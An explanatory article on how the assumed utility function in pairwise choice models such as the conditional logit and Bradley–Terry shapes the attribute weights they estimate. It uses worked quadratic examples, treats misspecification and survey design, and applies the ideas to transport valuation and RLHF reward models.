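# How the assumed utility function changes attribute weights learned from pairwise choices

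## What a pairwise choice model estimates

A pairwise choice model is a statistical model that uses a record of choices between two options to infer how much weight the chooser gives each attribute. An attribute is any measurable property of an option, such as the price of a train ticket, the waiting time for an operation or the length of a chatbot's answer. Transport planners fit these models to find out what travellers would pay for a faster journey. Market researchers use them to learn which product features attract buyers, and developers of language models use them to turn people's judgements about pairs of answers into a training signal. Fitting such a model requires an assumption about the form of the relation between an option's attributes and its value, and the estimated weights depend partly on that assumption.

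### From a choice to a probability

Suppose a commuter can take train A, which costs more, or train B, which takes longer. An analyst knows the two fares, the two journey times and which train the commuter took. The analyst does not know that the commuter slept badly, likes the seats on train B or misread the timetable. A random utility model deals with this ignorance by splitting the value of each option into two parts. Systematic utility, written u(A) and u(B), depends on the recorded attributes. Random error, written e(A) and e(B), covers everything else. The commuter takes train A if

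u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B).

A person chooses train A if e(B) − e(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The analyst cannot observe the errors and so cannot predict a single choice with certainty, but can calculate the probability of each choice by assuming how the errors vary.

The conditional logit, the most common model of this kind, assumes that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This is a single-peaked curve with a long right tail, and the probability that a draw falls below some value t is exp(−exp(−t)). Write d for the utility difference u(A) − u(B). If e(A) happens to equal t, train A wins when e(B) is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). The analyst then averages this probability over all the values that e(A) might take. With the substitution s = exp(−t), the average is the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−d))) for s from zero to infinity, and that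 integral has a very short answer:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. The same gain in utility therefore changes the probability a lot when the two utilities are close and very little when they are already far apart.

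Let systematic utility be a weighted sum of the attributes, u = b₁ × fare + b₂ × minutes. The utility difference is then b₁ times the difference in fares plus b₂ times the difference in minutes, and the formula becomes a logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome, with no intercept. The outcome is whether the commuter took train A, and the explanatory variables are the attribute differences. An analyst estimates b₁ and b₂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the log-likelihood of this model is strictly concave, so it has at most one peak and a search algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower one.

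### Where the formula comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two stimuli draws a value for each from a normal distribution and picks the higher one. Statisticians now call this model binary probit. It uses the normal curve where the logit uses the logistic curve. Ernst Zermelo wrote down the logistic version at about the same time to rate the players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts, and it is now named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same probabilities from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden then derived the formula from utility maximisation in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972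 working paper published in 1974.

For the psychologists Thurstone and Luce, the random error means that choice itself is probabilistic, so the same person may choose differently tomorrow. For McFadden, the chooser is deterministic and the error stands for what the analyst fails to observe. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) draws this contrast. The mathematics is the same under both readings because, as McFadden observed, one person who draws a fresh utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities who each choose once. But the second reading changes what the coefficients describe. If the choices come from many people, u is the "representative" taste of the group, which need not match any member's taste.

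The assumption of Gumbel errors probably matters little, so the assumptions about systematic utility deserve more of the analyst's attention. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites work by Stern from 1992 which suggests that the exact error distribution makes little difference in applications. With only two options, no data could distinguish the Gumbel distribution from its mirror image, because the difference between two errors follows the same logistic curve in both cases.

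Bradley and Terry's model is equivalent to the logit but uses different notation. Each player i has a positive strength, and the probability that i beats j is the strength of i divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4. If u is the logarithm of strength, this probability is the logistic function of u(i) − u(j), as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A tournament organiser needs no attributes, since each player has a separate score. An analyst who wants attribute weights replaces these scores with a function of the attributes. This leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, and the fitted function also gives predictions for options that nobody has yet compared.

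Both versions give every option one score, so the preferences must be consistent: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as an exception. Changing the shape of u can't account for a cycle like this, because any shape still gives each option one score.

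Developers use the same formula to train language models. A reward model, usually a neural network, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers train it to score the responses people preferred higher than the ones they rejected, then use the scores to train a language model further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common way to build a reward model is to take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a part that outputs one number. For each pair of responses, the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for pairwise data. It is the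 negative log-likelihood of the conditional logit, with the network's score in place of u, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the model as a binary logit. The same survey warns that pooling many people's judgements does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects whose comparisons went into the data and how the developers sampled them. The large difference from the commuter's case is that an analyst of train journeys picks the attributes and writes down u, whereas a reward model computes its score from the text of the prompt and response.

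### What choices cannot reveal

Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two utilities. If both trains gain 10 units of utility, the difference and the probabilities stay the same. Choices therefore cannot show whether an option is good in any absolute sense. Analysts set the zero point by convention, for example by fixing one option's utility at zero or requiring all the utilities to sum to zero. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers test reward models on held-out comparisons, calibration and downstream behaviour, and that they not read the raw score as an absolute utility.

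Under a linear utility, the fare also cancels when it is the same for both trains, so that choice carries no information about the fare coefficient. The commuter's age and income cancel in every comparison because they are the same whichever train the commuter takes. They can enter the model only by changing the weight of something that differs between the options, as when richer commuters mind the fare less.

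Choices also leave the overall size of the utilities undetermined, which causes more trouble in practice. If all the systematic utilities and all the errors were doubled, the commuter would make the same choices. More generally, infinitely many combinations of coefficients and error spread produce the same choice probabilities (Helveston 2022, *logitr*). We can learn only the size of systematic utility relative to the error from choices, which choice modellers call scale. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* writes each coefficient as a product with a scale parameter, because only the product can be estimated. That parameter is usually set to 1, which fixes the variance of each error at π²/6, or about 1.64, and the coefficients then have no natural units.

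If two groups of commuters have identical tastes, but the second group answers a survey in a hurry and makes errors twice as large, every coefficient for the second group will be half the size. An analyst comparing the results might wrongly conclude that the hurried commuters care less about both money and time. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes the extremes, where a chooser with vanishing errors always takes the option with the higher utility, and a chooser with enormous errors picks each option close to half the time, so the choices provide almost no information about utility.

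### Weights and trade-offs

An attribute's weight is the change in utility, u, per unit change in that attribute, with the other attributes held fixed. For small changes, this is the slope of u with respect to the attribute. In the commuter's linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the weight of a minute is the coefficient b₂. Scale affects b₂ as it does any other coefficient, and b₂ is hard to interpret on its own.

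Ratios of weights are easier to use than individual weights because the unknown scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The marginal rate of substitution between two attributes is the weight of the first divided by the weight of the second, and it gives the amount of the second that offsets one unit of the first. If the second attribute is money, the ratio is willingness to pay. If the estimated coefficients are −0.4 per euro of fare and −0.08 per minute of travel, a minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility as much as 0.20 euros of fare, and an hour as much as 12 euros. In the hurried group, both coefficients are half as large, at −0.2 and −0.04, but the ratio is still 0.20.

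Carson and Czajkowski (2018), in *A New Baseline Model for Estimating Willingness to Pay*, trace the calculation to Lisco's 1967 dissertation at the University of Chicago, which used a probit model of travel choices to put a value on time. Thousands of studies have since used the calculation. They also explain that the correctly calculated standard error of the ratio is infinite. Analysts normally assume that the estimated cost coefficient has a normal sampling distribution, which always leaves some probability that the true coefficient is close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any value. Carson and Czajkowski propose an exponential transformation that keeps the cost coefficient away from zero. When the coefficient is many standard errors from zero, the usual confidence intervals for the ratio still tend to work tolerably well.

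An analyst can also express utility in money from the start by dividing the whole utility function by the size of the price coefficient instead of by the spread of the errors. The coefficients of the other attributes are then in euros. Helveston notes that analysts can compare these coefficients across datasets because they no longer depend on the spread of the errors.

### The shape of utility

The discussion so far has assumed that an extra minute on the train matters equally whether the journey takes ten minutes or two hours. This is an assumption about functional form, the shape of the relation between attributes and utility, and the logit formula does not require it. Fitting the model as a logistic regression requires u to be linear in the coefficients, but not in the attributes, so an analyst can enter the square of an attribute, its logarithm or a set of steps. McFadden allowed the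 explanatory variables to be complicated non-linear functions of the raw data, and Li and Xu likewise pass each option's attributes through a fixed transformation before weighting them.

A small example, with one attribute x, shows what this does to the idea of a weight. The attribute could be the number of paragraphs in an answer or the number of sessions in a course, something of which the chooser wants more up to a point. Suppose the true utility is

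u(x) = 2x − 0.2x²

and the options have x at level 1, 3 or 5. The slope of this function is 2 − 0.4x.

| Level of x | Utility | Weight of x at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |

For each pair of levels, the logistic formula turns the difference in utility into a choice probability. The explanatory variables in the regression are the differences in x and in x².

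| Comparison | Difference in x | Difference in x² | Difference in utility | Probability that the higher level wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| 5 over 3 | 2 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| 5 over 1 | 4 | 24 | 3.2 | 0.961 |

An analyst who fitted the quadratic form to enough of these choices would recover coefficients close to 2 and −0.2. The first is the slope at x = 0, a level that none of the options has, and the second determines how fast the slope falls. Neither is the weight of x at any level on offer. The weight is 1.6 at level 1, 0.8 at level 3, and zero at level 5, where the chooser wants no more x.

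The weight on x still varies with its level when it is expressed as a ratio to another attribute's weight. If the options also have a price, and price enters utility linearly with a coefficient of −0.4 per euro, the chooser would pay for a small increase in x at a rate of 4 euros per unit at level 1, 2 euros at level 3 and nothing at level 5. Changing the scale of utility does not remove the variation either. If the errors were twice as large, the fitted coefficients would be 1 and −0.1 and the three probabilities would fall to 0.769, 0.599 and 0.832, but the weight at level 1 would still be twice the weight at level 3, and utility would still peak at 5.

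A linear utility function has one coefficient on x. Whatever its value, the model predicts the same probability for 3 versus 1 as for 5 versus 3, because the difference in x is 2 in both comparisons. The true probabilities are 0.917 and 0.690.

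## How a wrong functional form changes the weights

A linear model could not match both probabilities even with more choices. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a single coefficient between the values that would fit each comparison alone. Its value depends on which comparisons the analyst included and how often.

### What the estimate converges to

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) built on work by Huber and Berk to show that, under general conditions, a maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the true probabilities lie outside the assumed family. The limit is the set of coefficients whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Econometricians call this limit the pseudo-true value, and the pseudo-true weight is the attribute weight that an analyst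 reads from it.

For one comparison in which the first option wins with true probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. It grows without limit as q approaches 1 while p stays below 1, so the penalty is large when a model assigns a probability near 1 to an outcome that often doesn't happen.

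Maximum likelihood minimises this quantity. Over many repetitions of the comparison, the average log-likelihood per choice tends to p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This equals p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) minus D(p, q), and only D(p, q) depends on the coefficients. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the same argument for parametric models in general.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the usual Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. They also constructed preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce and trained on samples of them. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error of the learned scores around the predicted limit fell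 from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities still differed from the true ones by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 when the model was correct, and most of that gap would remain however much data they added.

For the running example, let the true utility be u(x) = b₁x + b₂x², with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −0.2, and let the analyst fit u(x) = bx. From here on, d stands for the difference between the two levels of x in a comparison and m for their sum. The difference in squares is then dm, so the true utility difference is b₁d + b₂dm. Write σ for the logistic function. Setting the derivative of the average log-likelihood to zero gives the first-order condition

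E[d × (σ(b₁d + b₂dm) − σ(bd))] = 0,

where E is the average over the comparisons in the data. The analyst's b must make the errors in the predicted probabilities cancel out after multiplying each by d. It need not make any one of them small.

If the three pairs are equally frequent, the solution is b = 0.738. The fitted model predicts 0.814 for 3 over 1, which is 0.103 too low, and 0.814 for 5 over 3, which is 0.124 too high. For 5 over 1, it predicts 0.950, which is 0.010 too low. When each error is multiplied by its d (2, 2 and 4, respectively), the results add up to zero apart from rounding.

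### The slope at the average midpoint

The first-order condition has no closed solution in general, but an approximation shows what b measures. When utility differences are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Substituting this into the condition removes the constants and leaves

E[d × (b₁d + b₂dm − bd)] ≈ 0,

and solving for b gives

b ≈ b₁ + b₂ × E[d²m] / E[d²].

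The true weight of x at any level is the slope b₁ + 2b₂x, which equals b₁ + b₂m at a pair's midpoint, x = m/2. The linear coefficient is therefore approximately the true weight at the average midpoint of the pairs shown, with each pair counting in proportion to d², the squared difference between its two levels of x.

In the example, d² is 4, 4 and 16 and m is 4, 8 and 6. The ratio E[d²m]/E[d²] is 144/24 = 6, which corresponds to an average midpoint of 3, so the approximation gives 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8. The exact value is 0.738. The two differ because the logistic function is curved. Each pair's actual influence is d² multiplied by the average steepness of the logistic function between the fitted and the true utility difference, and this steepness is low when one option is nearly always chosen. The approximation gives the comparison of 5 with 1 two-thirds of the total influence, but its exact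 share is 36 per cent because the higher level is chosen 96 per cent of the time. The comparison of 5 with 3, where choices are closest to an even split, has a share of 40 per cent instead of 17. Its larger share lowers the coefficient because its midpoint is 4, where an extra unit of x adds less utility.

The amount of noise therefore also affects a misspecified weight in a way that rescaling cannot undo. Doubling the errors halves a correct model's coefficients. The linear coefficient would instead fall from 0.738 to 0.394, slightly more than half its original value, because the noisier choices lie closer to the straight part of the logistic curve.

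### The same preferences with different pairs

Under this approximation, the estimated weight depends on the survey design. If an analyst changes which levels of x appear together, the average midpoint changes, and so does the estimated weight, even though the chooser's preferences stay the same.

| Comparisons in the data | Average midpoint, weighted by d² | Approximate linear weight | Exact linear weight |
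|---|---|---|---|
| Only 3 against 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Three of 3 against 1 for each 5 against 3 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 against 1 and 5 against 3 equally often | 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All three pairs equally often | 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Only 5 against 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only 5 against 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The weight is three times as large in the first row as in the last. Suppose two research teams survey people with identical preferences, but one offers them 1 or 3 units of x and the other offers them 3 or 5. With a price coefficient of −0.4 per euro, the first team would report a willingness to pay of 3 euros per unit and the second 1 euro. Each team's model would fit its own data perfectly, because one coefficient can always reproduce one probability. Both teams would have calculated correctly, but they would have measured the slope over different ranges of x and each reported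 it as the single weight of x.

More extreme designs can also change the sign. The true utility peaks at x = 5 and is 4.2 at both x = 3 and x = 7. If every comparison were 7 against 3, the linear weight would be zero, and the analyst would conclude that people don't care about x. If every comparison were 7 against 5, the weight would be −0.4.

### How the error spreads to other attributes

In real choices, the options differ in several attributes, and assuming the wrong utility curve for one attribute can change the estimated weight of another. This error is most serious when the omitted curvature is correlated with differences in another attribute.

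Suppose that the options in the example also have a price, with a true coefficient of −0.4 per euro, and that the seller charges x²/2 euros for x units. The prices are then 0.50, 4.50 and 12.50 euros at levels 1, 3 and 5. True utility is 2x − 0.2x² − 0.4 × price. But x² is twice the price, so the same utility can be written as

2x − 0.8 × price.

A model that is linear in x and price fits these choices perfectly, but its price coefficient is twice the correct value. It gives a willingness to pay of 2.50 euros for a unit of x at every level, but the correct figure falls from 4 euros at level 1 to zero at level 5. No test of fit on these data could detect the error, because the wrong and right models predict identical probabilities. To tell them apart, the analyst would need options whose prices don't follow the same formula.

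When the correlation is weaker, the small-difference approximation gives the size of the shift. The price coefficient in the choice model moves by roughly b₂ times the price coefficient from a regression of the difference in x² on the differences in x and price. In the example this is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which accounts for the whole shift. If the analyst sets prices independently of x, the price coefficient from the regression is zero and this kind of error disappears.

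A smaller error remains even then, because whatever the model leaves out adds to the random error. In a linear regression, an omitted variable that is unrelated to the others only makes the estimates noisier. In a logit it also shrinks them, just as larger errors shrank the hurried commuters' coefficients. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, traces the argument to Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, and gives the shrinkage factor as

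1 / √(1 + v/3.29),

where v is the variance of the omitted part of the utility difference and 3.29, or π²/3, is the variance that the logit fixes for the difference between the two errors. The factor is only approximate for a logit, since the omitted part and the logistic error do not usually add up to another logistic error. Cramer tested it by generating choices from two independent attributes of equal importance and then dropping one. The formula predicted a factor of about 0.70. Over 100 simulated samples, the remaining coefficient fell from an average of 1.000 to 0.664, so the change in the error's shape caused a little extra shrinkage. The attribute's average effect on the choice probability stayed at 0.129, because the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, where the logistic curve is steeper, and this offset the smaller coefficient.

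Missed curvature has a similar effect. If the price varies independently of x in the equal mix of three pairs, a straight line with slope 0.8 misses the true utility difference by 0.8 for 3 against 1, by −0.8 for 5 against 3 and by nothing for 5 against 1. The variance v of these errors is about 0.43, so the formula predicts that the price coefficient will shrink by a factor of 0.94, from −0.40 to −0.38. Solving the first-order conditions directly for small price differences gives −0.375. The coefficient on x also shrinks, from 0.80 to 0.74, so the ratio of the two coefficients puts the value of a unit of x at 1.97 euros, close to the correct value of 2 euros at the average midpoint, level 3. The ratio does not give the value of a unit at levels 1 and 5.

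### When ratios survive

That result depends on a convenient design. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gives more general conditions under which a model with the wrong error distribution still recovers every coefficient up to one common multiple, so that all the ratios are correct. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2025) states the requirements as follows, where the attributes for pairwise data are the differences between the two options.

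- The distribution of the random error may depend on the attributes only through the true systematic utility difference. Ruud assumed something stronger, that the error is independent of the attributes altogether.
- Among comparisons with the same true utility difference, the average value of each attribute must be a linear function of that utility difference. This holds if the attributes follow a multivariate normal distribution or another elliptical one.

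Maximum likelihood has a separate first-order condition for each coefficient. Under these two requirements, the conditions reduce to the same two equations, which one common multiplier and an intercept can satisfy. Ruud had assumed that a suitable multiplier existed, and Chang and colleagues proved that it does and that it is positive. The sign matters because a multiplier of zero would make every effect zero and a negative one would reverse every effect.

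Survey designs with a few fixed levels per attribute generally violate the second requirement. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, points out that Ruud himself conceded it was too restrictive to apply widely. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, give a bound on the error in the ratios for a linear regression when the requirement fails.

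More importantly for functional form, these results assume that true utility is linear in the attributes. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, Li and Duan allow the curve that turns utility into an outcome to take any shape, but the outcome may depend on the attributes only through a single weighted sum. So the theory covers an analyst who uses a logistic curve where a normal curve would be right, but not one who leaves out an x² term that belongs in the utility function. The curvature that a linear model misses in a pair is b₂d multiplied by the distance of m from its average, so it tends to be larger in pairs whose options are further apart. This missed curvature acts like a random error whose variance depends on the attributes, which breaks the first requirement.

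Misspecification can badly distort the ratios between coefficients. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, computed pseudo-true coefficients for a conditional logit when the true coefficients were −2 and 1. In the three designs with two options, omitting even the strongest random effect in the study left the ratio between −1.75 and −2.22, close to the true −2. When the model ignored strong differences in error variance, the ratio ranged from −1.07 to −2.51. Guggisberg varied the error and kept the utility linear, so these figures don't measure the bias from curvature, but they do show that we can't safely assume misspecification shrinks all coefficients by the same factor.

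Robust standard errors, which many analysts report as a precaution against misspecification, don't solve the problem because they estimate how much the coefficient varies around its pseudo-true value. In the most severely misspecified two-option cases with 1,000 people, Guggisberg found that nominal 80 per cent intervals with robust errors contained the pseudo-true value of the first coefficient in 87 to 89 per cent of simulations and the true value in almost none.

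### The defence of the linear form as a local approximation

Many analysts use a linear form even though they know utility is not linear. They argue that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so a linear coefficient gives a reasonable average weight. The midpoint approximation supports this argument but also shows its limits.

For a quadratic utility, the true weight at a distance h from the average midpoint differs from the weight at that midpoint by 2b₂h. In the example, the weight is 0.8 at the midpoint and falls by 0.4 per unit of x, so the relative error is h/2. An analyst who can tolerate a 10 per cent error may use the linear weight for levels between 2.8 and 3.2, but the options run from 1 to 5. At level 1 the true weight is double the one at the midpoint, and at level 5 it is zero. The defence is therefore sound for an attribute that varies little compared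 with the distance over which its weight changes, such as train fares that all fall within a euro of each other. It is weak when designers spread the levels widely, as they often do to get precise estimates, since wide pairs give more information about a linear coefficient.

How much a wrong functional form matters also depends on what the analyst wants to know. For predicting the winners of further comparisons drawn from the same mix, the linear model in the example does as well as the true one. Both pick the higher level in all three pairs and are right 86 per cent of the time. The linear model's probabilities are off by up to 12 percentage points, but counting correct predictions does not reveal this. Estimates of average effects on choice probabilities are also fairly reliable, for the reason Cramer's simulations illustrate.

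Applying the fitted linear model beyond the original pairs is much riskier. The model predicts that people would choose level 7 over level 5 with a probability of 0.81, but the true probability is 0.31. A positive linear weight has no peak, so anyone who uses the fitted utility to design the best option will keep adding x and end up where the model is least reliable. Comparing weights between studies is also risky, because a difference in the levels offered can change the weights in the same way as a difference in taste.

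A linear utility function also fails when utility drops suddenly. A traveller who must arrive within an hour cannot use a 70-minute train at any price, and a constant weight per minute cannot represent that. Tjiong (2019, *Impacts of survey design and model specification on willingness-to-pay estimates*) found by simulation that analysts who ignore such time limits can greatly overestimate the value of travel time.

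A model's assumptions can make an estimate look far more certain than the choices alone justify. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalysed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians chose between programmes to improve streams, forests and bird populations. Under a mixed logit, which lets the weights vary between people, the estimated value of one set of improvements was $49 for the average household. Banzhaf then replaced the assumed utility function with much weaker requirements: that utility be continuous, increase with income and never fall as the environment improves, and that indifference curves have the usual convex shape. The same choices were compatible with any value from $44 to $210. The second method also drops the logit's assumptions about random error, so functional form accounts for only part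 of that range.

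## Choosing comparisons that can reveal curvature

An analyst who doubts that utility is linear can fit a curve and see whether it explains the choices better. This works only if the comparisons contain information about curvature. Some ordinary-looking sets of pairs contain none, and asking more people the same questions doesn't help.

### Why midpoints must vary

Because xA² − xB² = (xA − xB)(xA + xB), the quadratic utility difference is d(b₁ + b₂m), where d is again the difference between the two levels and m is their sum. If m is the same in every pair, the choices depend on b₁ and b₂ only through b₁ + b₂m, the slope of the utility function at the pairs' common midpoint.

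Suppose a survey compares 5 with 1 and 4 with 2. The differences in x and x² are (4, 24) and (2, 12). The second vector is exactly half the first, so the survey can identify only b₁ + 6b₂, which is 0.8 in the example. The true utility 2x − 0.2x², the straight line 0.8x and the curve −0.4x + 0.2x² all give probabilities of 0.961 and 0.832 for the two pairs. Yet the weight implied by the last curve rises from zero at level 1 to 1.6 at level 5, the reverse of the true pattern.

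Adding 3 against 1 solves the problem, because its differences are (2, 8). The log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the utility difference in a logit, so the analyst has

2b₁ + 8b₂ = 2.4 (3 against 1)

2b₁ + 12b₂ = 1.6 (4 against 2).

Subtracting one from the other gives b₂ = −0.2, and then b₁ = 2.

Pairs with a common midpoint hide any part of the utility function that is symmetric around that midpoint, because that part adds the same amount to both options. They can still reveal other departures from a straight line. For the comparisons of 5 with 1 and 4 with 2, linear and quadratic utilities both give differences in a ratio of two to one. A cubic term contributes 124 to the first and 56 to the second, so an S-shaped utility would be detectable from these pairs.

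### How many levels

If an attribute has only two levels, every pair in which it differs has the same midpoint. The choices then reveal only one utility difference, which a straight line or a curve can fit equally well. Torres, Hanley and Riera (2009) note in *The implications of incorrect utility function specification for welfare measurement* that two levels can represent only a linear effect and that a quadratic needs at least three.

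Two levels can still be enough to value the change between them. Torres and colleagues simulated choices between beaches to value a change in one attribute from level 6 to level 2. The change was worth 9 units of money under their linear utility, 6 under their quadratic and 5.5 under their stepped one. A survey that offers only levels 2 and 6 measures the value of that whole change, whichever utility is true, but it can't show what half the change would be worth.

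With three levels, a quadratic and a model with a free effect for each level fit identically, so no choice among those levels can favour one over the other. Suppose the levels are 1, 3 and 5, the utility of level 1 is fixed at zero, and the free effects of levels 3 and 5 are 2.4 and 3.2. A quadratic can pass through any three points, so it reproduces both numbers, with b₂ = (u(1) − 2u(3) + u(5))/8 as the coefficient on the squared term. The two models can differ only at levels that were not shown. At level 4, the quadratic gives a utility of 3.0, while a straight line between the free effects for levels 3 and 5 gives 2.8. Three levels can still reject a form with a single coefficient, such as a logarithm. Under a logarithm, the step from 3 to 5 adds 46 per cent as much utility as the step from 1 to 3, but in this example it adds 33 per cent.

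A fourth level provides one more utility difference than a quadratic needs, so the quadratic can be tested. If the levels are equally spaced, u₄ − 3u₃ + 3u₂ − u₁ must be zero under a quadratic. A fifth level provides a second check and helps to locate sudden changes. The stepped utility in the beach simulations jumps at 3 and at 5. Levels 2, 4 and 6 put one level on each step, so they can measure the steps' heights but locate each jump only to within a two-unit gap. The five-level version, 2 to 6, narrows each gap to one unit.

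### The rank condition

Extra levels don't help if the pairs combine them badly, as the four-level survey of 5 against 1 and 4 against 2 shows. Li and Xu give a condition that covers any utility function that is linear in its coefficients, including quadratics, steps and lines with fixed bends. Such a function has k coefficients, each multiplying a fixed feature of the option, such as x, x² or price. Linking every two options that the survey compares sorts the options into g separate groups. The condition uses a matrix with one row per option, g columns that mark the option's group, and k columns that hold its features. If the coefficients are otherwise unrestricted, the choice probabilities determine all of them if and only if this matrix has rank k + g, meaning that all its columns are linearly independent. This is equivalent to requiring k linearly independent feature differences among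 the compared pairs.

The survey that compares level 5 with level 1 and level 4 with level 2 has two groups and two coefficients, so its matrix needs rank 4 but has rank 3. Adding a comparison of level 3 with level 1 raises the rank to 4. The options still form two groups, since nobody compares level 1, 3 or 5 with level 2 or 4.

Such data would not be enough to fully estimate a model with a separate score for each option. As Fang and colleagues note, a global ranking needs a connected set of comparisons, because otherwise the scores in one group could all rise by the same amount without changing any choice. Shared coefficients prevent this. Li and Xu give an example with four options described by two yes-or-no attributes. One pair compares (0, 0) with (1, 1), and the other compares (0, 1) with (1, 0). Choices in the first pair depend on the sum of the two weights and choices in the second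 depend on their difference, so the two pairs together determine both weights.

Only the assumed utility function connects the groups, and these two comparisons cannot test it. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 0.5, but having both attributes together adds a further 0.6. Option (1, 1) then beats (0, 0) by 2.1, and (1, 0) beats (0, 1) by 0.5. An analyst who assumes no interaction would report weights of 1.3 and 0.8, which fit both comparisons perfectly. A third comparison, (1, 0) against (0, 0), would reveal the interaction. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons also fall into separate groups, and any constant added to the utility of every response to a prompt cancels.

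### Enough data to estimate, and enough to estimate well

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows the choice probabilities. In a finite sample, the maximum likelihood estimate can fail to exist even when the condition holds, because the answers may fit a pattern so closely that the likelihood keeps rising as some coefficient grows without limit. Li and Xu distinguish the number of choices that makes a unique estimate very likely to exist from the larger number that makes it accurate.

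For existence, and leaving out logarithmic terms, a sufficient number is some multiple of

B³ × μ × k^1.5.

Here B is an upper limit on the odds in any pair, so it must be at least 24.5 if the survey includes the pair 5 against 1. The coherence level, μ, measures how unevenly the questions cover the coefficients, and its best value is 1. If the two pairs of yes-or-no options appear equally often, μ is 1. If one pair appears once and the other 99 times, μ is 50, because repeating one question doesn't make up for rarely asking the other.

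For the estimated utility differences to be about as accurate as any method could guarantee, the sufficient number of choices grows with k² instead of k^1.5, where k is the number of coefficients. Logit estimates have a small-sample bias as well as random error. The bias shrinks faster than the random error as choices accumulate, but it also grows faster with the number of coefficients, so it can be the larger of the two in a survey that estimates many coefficients. Quadrupling the coefficients multiplies the k^1.5 requirement by 8 and the k² requirement by 16. Both are sufficient conditions with unspecified constants, so they indicate how the amount of data needed grows, but not how many people to recruit.

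### When the error distribution is unknown too

All these calculations convert probabilities into utility differences with the logistic curve. Suppose instead that the probability of choosing A over B is some unknown increasing function F of u(A) − u(B). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, calls this a strong utility representation. Gérard Debreu published sufficient conditions for it in 1958:

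- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to one.
- If A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D.
- The options are rich enough to leave no gaps: if one option beats A more often than some rate q and another beats A less often, a third beats A at exactly that rate.

Under these conditions utility is cardinal, meaning that the choices determine everything about it except its zero point and its unit. The analyst can then detect curvature by comparing the sizes of utility differences. In the example, 3 is chosen over 1 with probability 0.917, and 5 over 3 with probability 0.690. The first utility difference must be larger whatever the form of F, so the weight of x must fall as x increases.

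The analyst can also measure how fast marginal utility falls by including intermediate levels of x. Suppose the levels are 1, 1.54, 2.17, 3 and 5, and each level after the first is chosen over the one before it with probability 0.69. The four steps then add equal amounts of utility, even though they widen from 0.54 to 2 units of x. Comparisons across two, three and four steps give probabilities of 0.832, 0.917 and 0.961, which show the shape of F.

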